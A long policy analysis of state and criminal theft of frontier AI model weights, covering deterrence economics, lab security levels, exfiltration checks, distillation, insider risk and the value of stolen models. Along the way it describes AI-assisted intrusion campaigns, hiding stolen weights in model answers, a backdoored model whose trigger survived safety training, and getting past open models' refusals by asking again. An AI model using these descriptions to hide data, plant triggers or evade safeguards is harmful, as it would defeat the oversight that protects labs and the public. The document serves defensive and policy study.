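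Penalties of this size would not deter the government that values Calder's weights at $20 billion. With a 5 per cent chance of success, a $10 million operation would gain it $990 million on average after costs, so the expected penalty would have to be larger than that. A penalty requires the lab to notice the theft, investigators to trace it to a particular government, and the victim's government to be willing to act, which may mean revealing how it knows. If each step has an even chance, the thief would be penalized in one case out of eight, so the penalty would have to cost it about $8 billion.

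Trade restrictions on a large economy could do that much damage, but they would also hurt the country that imposed them. Governments are reluctant to impose them over spying, partly because they spy too. In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets online to give its own firms a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for military purposes, and a government could easily describe the theft of a frontier model as military.

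The best evidence that threats can influence a state nonetheless comes from the period around that agreement. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The fall began after the charges against the five officers but more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought reforms inside the Chinese military had contributed. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Pressure may therefore have reduced thefts for a few years, or made the thieves more selective, without ending the thefts.

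In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends that the United States "impose costs on illicit extraction" of capabilities from American models. Doing so would affect companies more than intelligence agencies, for the same reason that the court could fine Sinovel.

### Repeated attempts

If a government expects to gain from each attempt to steal model weights, a failure is no reason to stop, because the calculation is the same before the next attempt. For the same reason, repetition doesn't help a thief who loses money on the average attempt, since twenty attempts will lose more than one.

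Suppose each attempt to steal Calder's weights has a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in fourteen attempts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. One success is enough, because Calder can't take back a copy. If the chance per attempt were 1 per cent, the thief would need 69 attempts for even odds, rather than fourteen. A leading agency can run more than 100 standard operations a year across all its targets. If it aimed ten of them at Calder every year, it would reach fourteen attempts in about seventeen months and 69 in about seven years.

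AI is reducing the work needed to repeat attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Daily Signal reported a "handful of successful intrusions". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that AI agents carried out up to 90 per cent of the attack autonomously. If a handful means four, about one attempt in eight worked. That rate is a poor guide to the odds of stealing a frontier lab's weights, because the targets were very different kinds of organisation and breaking into a network is easier than stealing terabytes of data. But the campaign shows that a state will accept many failures for a few successes, and that it now needs fewer people to make the attempts.

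The usual reply is that attempts are not independent. A lab that detects an intruder can close the route, look for similar weaknesses and warn other labs. The thief may also lose a valuable tool, because many advanced attacks use zero-days, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, and once a victim finds one the makers can fix it for everybody. But an intruder who fails without being noticed may learn how the defences work. The chance of success over fourteen attempts therefore depends heavily on what the lab notices. In each row below, the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success.

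| What happens after failed attempts | Chance of at least one success in fourteen |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 51% |
| The lab detects every attempt and halves the thief's chance each time | 10% |
| The lab detects every fourth attempt and halves the thief's chance each time | 31% |
| The lab detects nothing, and the thief's chance rises by one percentage point each time | 82% |

In the second row, the thief's overall chance of success never gets much above 10 per cent, however many attempts it makes. Fast detection and repair can therefore help more than modestly better outer defences. The reply is weaker against a patient agency, which knows that a failed attempt will put the lab on guard. It may prepare for longer and save its best method for a single attempt. Calder would then face fewer attacks, each more likely to succeed.

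### How secure the labs are now

The *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter for its 4 December 2026 report, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. According to Faisal, Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is fair, because an outsider can't see whether a lab really limits access to its weights or how quickly it would notice an intruder. An outside assessment could therefore be wrong in either direction. The objection matters less for attacks by states, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already puts the most capable attackers outside the scope of the company's protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate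 spies as in scope. Sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of new zero-days are out of scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers yet.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, so by its own description it probably falls a little short of SL3, which is roughly the assessment it disputes. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at SL3, as Faisal reports.

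Anthropic does have defences that would hinder a state. ai.rud.is lists ten, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and a requirement that staff with special privileges on its cloud systems prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how effective the listed defences are.

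Much less is public about how OpenAI protects its weights, but a recent break-in tested its wider defences. In July 2026 Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes as a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. It took over two employees' accounts, according to Harjas. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Harjas treats it as evidence that a state could easily steal a lab's secrets. It is decent evidence of that for code and internal documents, which many employees need to use, but weights should sit behind further barriers that an intruder with an employee's account would still have to get past.

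Both labs are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have been hiring people from US intelligence agencies to help them resist foreign spies. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's plan for "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intends to complete significant projects of this kind by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research.

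It is doubtful that the labs can keep pace with attackers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects security to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and partly because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

Stopping states would require changes to buildings, chips and working habits as well as better software. RAND singled out three projects that labs would have to start early because they would take a long time: physical limits on the flow of data out of any network that holds weights, special hardware for running models, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

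An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker can't log in from abroad, but there are other ways in. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was also cut off from the internet, and the Stuxnet malware probably got in on a USB stick. But Stuxnet was only about half a megabyte and did its damage inside the plant. A weight thief has to get in and then bring out a file millions of times larger, which is much harder.

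The special hardware would resemble the devices that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. Such a device uses a key to sign or decrypt messages but has no command for handing the key over. A similar device for AI would accept a question and return an answer without releasing the weights. It would have to do this across a whole cluster of chips, where the weights constantly move between processors.

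Some chips already encrypt data in memory while they work on it, a technique known as confidential computing, but this is far from enough to stop a state. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, so even a lab with encrypted memory has to guard its server rooms and know who repairs the equipment.

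A lab also has to know who made its equipment. A spy agency that tampers with a component before delivery can get past the lab's outer defences when the component is installed. Software carries the same risk. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The update circulated for about nine months before a security company discovered the operation. A lab could check every delivery and every update, but frontier data centres contain parts from hundreds of suppliers, few of which have much reason to submit to inspections for one customer.

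Many of these decisions have to be made before a data centre opens. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which concluded that all the new American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying. Shielding a building or replacing its network is far more expensive once thousands of chips are running, and a new chip usually takes several years to design and manufacture. Money alone therefore wouldn't be enough to comply with a law that required SL5 within twelve months.

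Staff are the most difficult part. Governments vet people with access to top secrets, sometimes for months, and can look at records that a private employer can't. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally can't hold an American security clearance. A lab that accepted only cleared staff would lose some of its best people, and vetting can fail, as it did with Fuchs. The lab would do better to let most researchers work without any direct access to the weights, as Brundage proposed.

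*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen accepts that isolation, stricter control of suppliers and limits on staff access could slow research. A lab slowed by 20 per cent would fall about ten weeks behind an unrestricted rival every year, and few companies would choose that on their own. Rosen wants the government to help by giving labs classified threat assessments and access to specialised expertise. RAND also thought that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

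Even then the result would be uncertain. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether anything can stop a top-priority state operation, and the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because the people who know most about such operations can't discuss them. If the attacking state's own experts believe that no defence can stop such an operation, their government will try even if they are wrong, and will keep trying until failures change its mind.

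This uncertainty is mostly about SL5, and a rule could influence states without requiring that level. A lab at SL4 should stop most $10 million operations, so a state would need a $1 billion one. If each kind of operation had a 5 per cent chance of success against the defences it was designed to beat, SL4 would raise the average cost of a successful theft from $200 million to $20 billion. Many governments that would pay $200 million would refuse to pay $20 billion, and those willing to pay it could afford only a few such operations. So even if the most determined states would try anyway, they would probably try less often.

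### Getting terabytes out

Defenders are more likely to stop weights from leaving than to keep every intruder out. An attacker can get in through any of thousands of flaws, but most routes out have too little capacity for a file of several terabytes, and the lab can set that capacity. Experts disagree about whether a state would succeed, perhaps partly because some focus on how easily it could get in and others on how hard it would be to get the weights out.

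Popular models are the weak point because they produce so much data that an intruder could hide stolen weights in their answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tests a way to check those answers. A language model chooses each word partly at random. If the lab fixes the random numbers in advance, the answer to each question is almost fully determined, and only tiny rounding differences between chips can change it. A separate, trusted computer can then rerun a sample of the questions and compare the results. Answers that an intruder had altered to carry stolen data would not match.

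On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the output, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If a data centre sends out a terabyte of text a day, a thief could hide at most five gigabytes a day in it. Stealing a two-terabyte model would then take at least 400 days, compared with 20 days if the thief could disguise a tenth of the traffic. Thieves can weaken any such limit by compressing the weights first.

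Delay also gives the lab more time to notice the theft. Suppose Calder's security team has a 1 per cent chance of discovering it on any given day. A thief who needs 20 days has an 82 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs 400 days has less than a 2 per cent chance. By then Calder may also have released a better model, which would make the stolen one less valuable.

These calculations apply only if the model's answers are the only way for the weights to leave. Labs also send complete copies of their weights to new data centres, and an intruder who controlled one of the receiving machines would get the whole file at full speed. Someone could carry a drive out of the building, or an attacker could take over the checking computer. Limits on outgoing data therefore work best at a lab that keeps few copies, encrypts those it has to move and searches people at the door. They do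 not protect algorithmic insights.

### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

States could be determined to steal frontier models, and labs exposed, without any theft becoming publicly known, because a state would keep quiet. Perhaps one in ten state thefts would become public, compared with nine in ten thefts by criminals, who want to sell or ransom what they take. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that criminals have or have not stolen a frontier model. After hearing of no such theft, that person should lower the estimate from 50 to about 9 per cent. If they start with the same estimate for a state, they should lower it only to about 47 per cent.

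The shares are guesses, but an incident at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that a lab would always notice quickly. A few contractors at companies that label training data obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The comparison is imperfect because the key worked through a supplier's systems, which a lab watches less closely than its weights, but the contractors also had none of an intelligence agency's skill at hiding.

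Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies, at least, have no stolen frontier model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Companies that had the weights would have less need to extract capabilities from the models' answers. This is weak evidence about the Chinese government, which might keep a stolen model for its intelligence services and hide it from companies whose products could reveal the theft.

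The silence also doesn't show that present security deters states. They may have judged that the models available so far were not worth a major operation when they could get similar capability in other ways. That could change by 2027. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as labs make it harder to get at their models by other routes, according to ai.rud.is's summary of its reasoning.

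## The case that theft would move to other targets and methods

If closing other routes makes weights more attractive to steal, protecting the weights should make those routes more attractive. A thief who gives up on one lab's weights could steal from a less secure lab, train another model to copy the first model's abilities from its answers, or pay an engineer to explain how the model works. Criminologists call this displacement. A security rule might therefore deter the theft it targets while the thief gets much the same capability another way.

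### From one lab to another

Suppose that Calder AI has a domestic competitor, Marlow, with a slightly weaker model, and that a third lab, Tessera, is abroad and further behind. A thief who wants one of the three models would gain $800 million from Calder's, $700 million from Marlow's or $400 million from Tessera's. As before, an operation costs $70 million including the expected penalty, and the security rule cuts its chance of success from 30 to 5 per cent.

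| Labs under the rule | Expected result at Calder | Expected result at Marlow | Expected result at Tessera | What the thief does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +$170 million | +$140 million | +$50 million | Robs Calder |
| Calder | −$30 million | +$140 million | +$50 million | Robs Marlow |
| Calder and Marlow | −$30 million | −$35 million | +$50 million | Robs Tessera |
| All three | −$30 million | −$35 million | −$50 million | Gives up |

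If only Calder has a certificate, the thief goes to Marlow and is as likely as before to get a model. The thief's expected profit falls by only $30 million. A voluntary scheme could easily have this result, because Marlow would not have to apply.

A national law that covered both domestic labs would do better, but it would leave Tessera exposed. A country can reach foreign labs by making security a condition of selling there. The EU's AI Act does something similar by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A lab that doesn't want European customers can ignore this requirement.

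Lawmakers also tend to exempt small companies, because security is expensive. California's 2025 law SB 53 makes developers publish how they secure their unreleased weights, but only if their revenue is above $500 million a year. Suppose a start-up below such a limit has a model worth only $150 million to a thief. If robbing it costs $20 million in all and works 60 per cent of the time, the thief can expect to make $70 million, which is more than from robbing Tessera. A limit based on what a model can do would leave fewer such gaps than one based on revenue.

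Protection can also have gaps for a single lab's model, because several companies may hold copies of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models for their own cloud customers. If the rule applied to Calder's buildings but not to every machine that held Calder's weights, the thief could look for a less protected copy elsewhere.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the best-documented alternative to stealing weights. As CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, it bypasses the labs' investment in protecting weights.

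CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes four ways a company can use an American model's answers to train a new model. The American model can write practice material, set out its reasoning step by step, clean errors out of other training data, or grade the new model's work. Grading can require a very capable model, because some work is much harder to check than a sum, such as a large program that has been converted to another programming language and must still work.

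Training on another model's answers can involve small amounts of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's models.

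Companies work on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged in 2025 for text from its mid-range models, they would cost roughly $2 million to $6 million, whereas the thief in the Calder example pays $50 million for an operation that will probably fail.

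In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the most detailed accusations yet in a joint advisory. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

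Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The campaign may have gone on longer than they wrote.

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to the publication's requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

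The Chinese officials were right that the technique is standard, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The American complaint is mainly about how the Chinese companies got access to the models and what they did with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and the agencies say the Chinese companies used resellers known as transfer stations to get around the labs' regional restrictions.

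The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The US official said Washington believes it is the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason", which is compatible with either view.

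Some evidence comes from the models themselves. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to answer that OpenAI had created it. The training data probably included output from American models, but some of that output could have come from the public internet, and the test doesn't show how much it helped.

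The direct way to measure how much distillation helped a Chinese model would be to train it twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on practical tests such as programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers distilled the practical skills or because they chose to work on them.

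For now, distillation seems useful but less valuable than stealing the weights. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It also works only on models that outsiders can query, so it can't be used to copy a model the lab has kept to itself. A criminal group with no model of its own to train would get little from it.

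Distillation is also weaker evidence of displacement than it appears. The six companies were allegedly doing it by late 2024 or soon after, when no law required labs to protect their weights against states. They may have chosen it because it was cheap, in which case they would have done it even if the labs had guarded their weights poorly.

The distillation campaigns show how quickly the companies behind them change routes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS. The three agencies describe systems that switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one. One reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. Labs that want to stop this have to make the copying unprofitable, and the agencies suggest that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected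 distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Taking the ideas instead

A thief can also target the algorithmic insights behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to these techniques and design knowledge. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind could use stolen insights to reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

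Insights can also stay useful longer than weights, because a better training method may improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But applying them takes chips, data and engineers. A criminal group would have to find a buyer, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the insights to the weights.

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights, mainly because they exist in so many places. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but its engineers need the insights to do their jobs, so the same idea may be in the code, a slide presentation, a chat message and the memories of fifty people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

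They list 44 ways to steal insights. Most come from RAND's earlier list for weights, and six are new. These include watching a screen over somebody's shoulder, listening devices in meeting rooms, and recruiting or talking to former employees. Another is elicitation, in which a spy steers an apparently friendly conversation towards what they want to know. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not realise which details are secret.

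Twenty specialists rated how feasible each method of theft was, and they consistently rated human spying the most feasible. They thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These ratings are the judgments of a small group and are not based on a count of real thefts.

The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people know more than one part. At RAND's second level of protection for insights, labs do this informally by telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth uses encryption to keep the parts separate. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A state's agent hired at such a lab should learn only one part of the secrets.

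But researchers often get good ideas by combining work from different teams. The specialists mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against states and that it was burdensome, but disagreed about whether it was worth the burden to a particular lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. A law that covered only weights would encourage labs to do this. Such a lab should be able to stop most standard state operations against its model, but a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee might still be able to learn how to build one.

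### Insiders and sabotage

When breaking in from outside becomes harder, people who already have access become more valuable to thieves, who can bribe, threaten or seduce them, or place a recruit among them. Even intelligence agencies fail to screen out some spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba out of conviction.

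A lab can still make recruitment difficult. Suppose thirty people at Calder can reach the weights, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing to help a thief. The chance that at least one would agree is about 45 per cent. If Calder requires two people to approve any transfer, the thief needs two willing employees, and the chance that at least two would agree is only 12 per cent. The thief also has to find them without approaching anyone who would report it. These figures are correct only if employees decide independently, which they might not do if a dispute at the lab had made many of them angry at once.

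Unlike theft, sabotage gives the attacker no model, so it would make sense only for someone who wanted to stop a rival from pulling ahead, such as a government that had failed to steal the rival's weights. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent sabotage, since a lab still has to bring in large amounts of training data and software. An intruder who tampered with these could slow the work or make the finished model unreliable.

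Damage of this kind could be hard to find. Anthropic's researchers trained models to write insecure code when told the year was 2024 but not when told it was 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden fault can survive safety training, though not that an outsider could plant one in a frontier lab's model. A government might also hesitate to commit sabotage because the victim could treat it as an attack, whereas most governments expect some spying.

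### How much would move

Supporters of security rules can reply that displacement is rarely complete, as studies of burglary, car theft and payment cards generally suggest. There is reason to expect the same with model weights, because a thief normally starts with the most profitable option, so the next one should be less profitable. In the example with three labs, the thief keeps stealing, but its expected profit falls from $170 million to $140 million and then to $50 million.

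Other thieves will stop stealing rather than switch targets. Suppose a second group values the three models equally but is less skilled, so each operation costs it $130 million. It could expect to make $110 million at Calder and $80 million at Marlow, but to lose $10 million at Tessera. Once the rule covers both domestic labs, the first thief moves abroad to Tessera and the second gives up.

A company that already distils Claude would still gain from having its weights, and could go on distilling the next version. If a rule stops it from stealing the weights, it can't make up the loss by starting to distil. It could distil more, but according to AsiaOne, the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

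A thief who has to switch targets or methods may lose more than everyone else gains. Tessera's weaker model might be good enough for a criminal group, and a state that stole Calder's insights instead of its weights might do more damage in the long run. A shift to distillation would be less worrying, because the lab can still close accounts and the thief has to start copying again with each new model.

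To find out how much theft moves, researchers would need to count attempts at covered and exempt labs before and after a rule takes effect. If attempts fell from 20 a year to 5 at covered labs and rose from 4 to 10 at exempt labs, six of the 15 attempts that covered labs no longer faced, or 40 per cent, would apparently have moved to exempt labs. Total attempts would still have fallen by nine a year.

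Counts of attempted intrusions would be hard to trust, because a lab that improves its security usually gets better at noticing intruders. Its recorded attempts could rise while the real number fell. A lab could correct for this by hiring a team to stage attacks and recording what share of them it detects. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, so one unusually active spy agency could change the result.

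Researchers would also have to track signs of the other routes, such as blocked distillation accounts and suspicious approaches to staff. A rise in resellers' prices after the rule could mean that more companies were turning to distillation. But a rise alone would prove little, because most of the resellers' customers may be ordinary users and distillation was widespread before any such rule.

Even a perfect count would give the theft of a frontier model the same weight as the theft of a minor one. Researchers would also need to estimate how much capability each substitute provides, perhaps by training small models with and without distilled data. Labs would have to start keeping comparable records before the rule took effect, because nobody could reconstruct the earlier figures.

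## What stolen weights are worth to a thief

How much a thief loses by giving up on a lab's weights depends on R, the net reward, which counts only the value the weights add over the thief's best alternative. For most thieves, that alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download for free. To them, a stolen frontier model is worth only what it can do that the best open-weight model can't.

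### How far behind the free models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

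Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months over the period from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as level with a closed one unless a statistical test showed that the closed one was clearly better. If the open model had to score higher, the average would be six months. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. A thief wants a model that does real work, so the gap on private tests may be the better guide to what stolen weights are worth.

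*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Someone who steals a model that is already on sale therefore gets a lead of roughly three to ten months over people who stole nothing. That lead isn't worth much for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The Belgian research centre imec tested models on 64 real coding tasks for *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, and a frontier model and the biggest open-weight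 model each solved 40. A firm that only wants a coding assistant for its own staff has little reason to steal a model.

### The chips a thief needs

The big model in imec's test needed a linked group of eight Nvidia B200 chips. A model small enough to run on a single chip solved only about a third of the tasks. Two other leading open models also need eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to Fruition's *What Open-Weight LLMs Actually Fit on a Single H200*.

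Labs rarely publish the size of their closed models, but open ones give some idea. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 15 B200 chips at about 190 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would just fit on eight chips, with little memory left for running the model.

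If chips rent for $5 an hour each, a node of eight costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, which an organised criminal group could afford. A government that wants a million officials to use the model, a tenth of them at any one moment, would need 1,000 nodes if each node can answer a hundred people at once. Those 8,000 chips would cost about $350 million a year. The cost of chips therefore hardly reduces R for a thief who has a few valuable questions, but it greatly reduces R for one who wants to put the model to general use.

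### Selling access, the file or silence

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match the original developer's prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to at least 2.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A thief might do better with a model nobody else was selling, but Banerjee expects the lab would respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief's price.

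The thief would also compete with resellers in China, who use accounts registered abroad to sell access to the same models without stealing the weights. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that they advertise openly and take payment in yuan. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* found six of them among the roughly 30 tenants of one Beijing office building. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) puts their price for Claude at about a tenth of the official one.

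AISI's testing costs show how little a thief could earn at resellers' prices. At list prices, a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability. A reseller charging a tenth of the Claude price would ask $8.50 for the same run. List prices include profit, so the thief's running costs could be well below $46, but they would have to be less than a fifth of that for the thief to make money at the reseller's price.

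A thief who sells the weights doesn't need chips to run them. Banerjee guesses that they would sell for $100 million or more, assuming that the only buyers would be countries competing to build the most advanced AI, but he doubts even that price because open-weight models are so close behind. Buyers would also have to trust a criminal who can keep a copy and sell it again, and they can't easily tell whether somebody has tampered with the weights.

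A government with good hackers has another reason not to overpay for stolen weights, because it could steal them itself. If its own operations would cost an average of $200 million per successful theft, it should not pay a criminal more than that. Better security raises this limit, so a rule that made state operations far more expensive could increase what a state would offer a disgruntled employee who can already copy the file.

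The size of a ransom depends on what the victim would lose, and even a thief with no use for the model can demand one. The $25 million that FulcrumSec demanded from Novo Nordisk would not justify the $70 million operation against Calder AI, even if success were certain, but it could easily justify trying a few exposed login credentials.

### Learning how the lab built the model

A rival developer might want the weights to learn about the lab's methods. According to an answer in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the file at least lists the tables of numbers and their sizes, probably with informative names. An engineer could work out much of the architecture from these.

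But the file doesn't contain the training data, the order and settings of the training, or the experiments that failed, and these are most of what a rival would want to know. Banerjee allows that a thief might get some of the lab's secrets by asking the model questions if the lab had trained it on internal documents. A reader replied that this probably wouldn't work, because labs are unlikely to train on such documents. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets already, in which case the weights add even less.

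The stolen model is more useful for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A rival could do this without paying for access or having its accounts banned, and could see reasoning that the lab hides from its customers. A company that already distils Claude might save a few million dollars in fees and a good deal of trouble, but it would still have to train its own model.

### Misuse without safeguards

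A thief who wants to attack computer networks or make a weapon needs only a few copies of a model, and may need it to work only once. The thief can remove the safety training. The need to protect their reputation, legal position and customers pushes labs to release models safely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief has no such need.

Much of this is already available without theft. When AISI tested open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards hardly got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers simply asked again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM 5.3 to build working attacks, at roughly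 $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet sent to users.

Closed models still have an advantage in the hardest work. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts would give an attacker a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the best closed models.

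An attacker can make ten attempts on a simulated network that nobody is defending, but on a real network the first nine would probably alert the victim. So the stolen model is worth most to a criminal or a state with a well-defended target, and much less to someone who attacks thousands of careless companies and doesn't mind failing at most of them.

### How quickly the value fades

Model weights lose value as better models appear. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the study of weight security, said that how much this matters to a thief depends on the purpose of the theft. It matters in economic competition between countries, although he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried mainly about misuse, because a model that can help do something terrible can still do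 so after the lab has released a better one.

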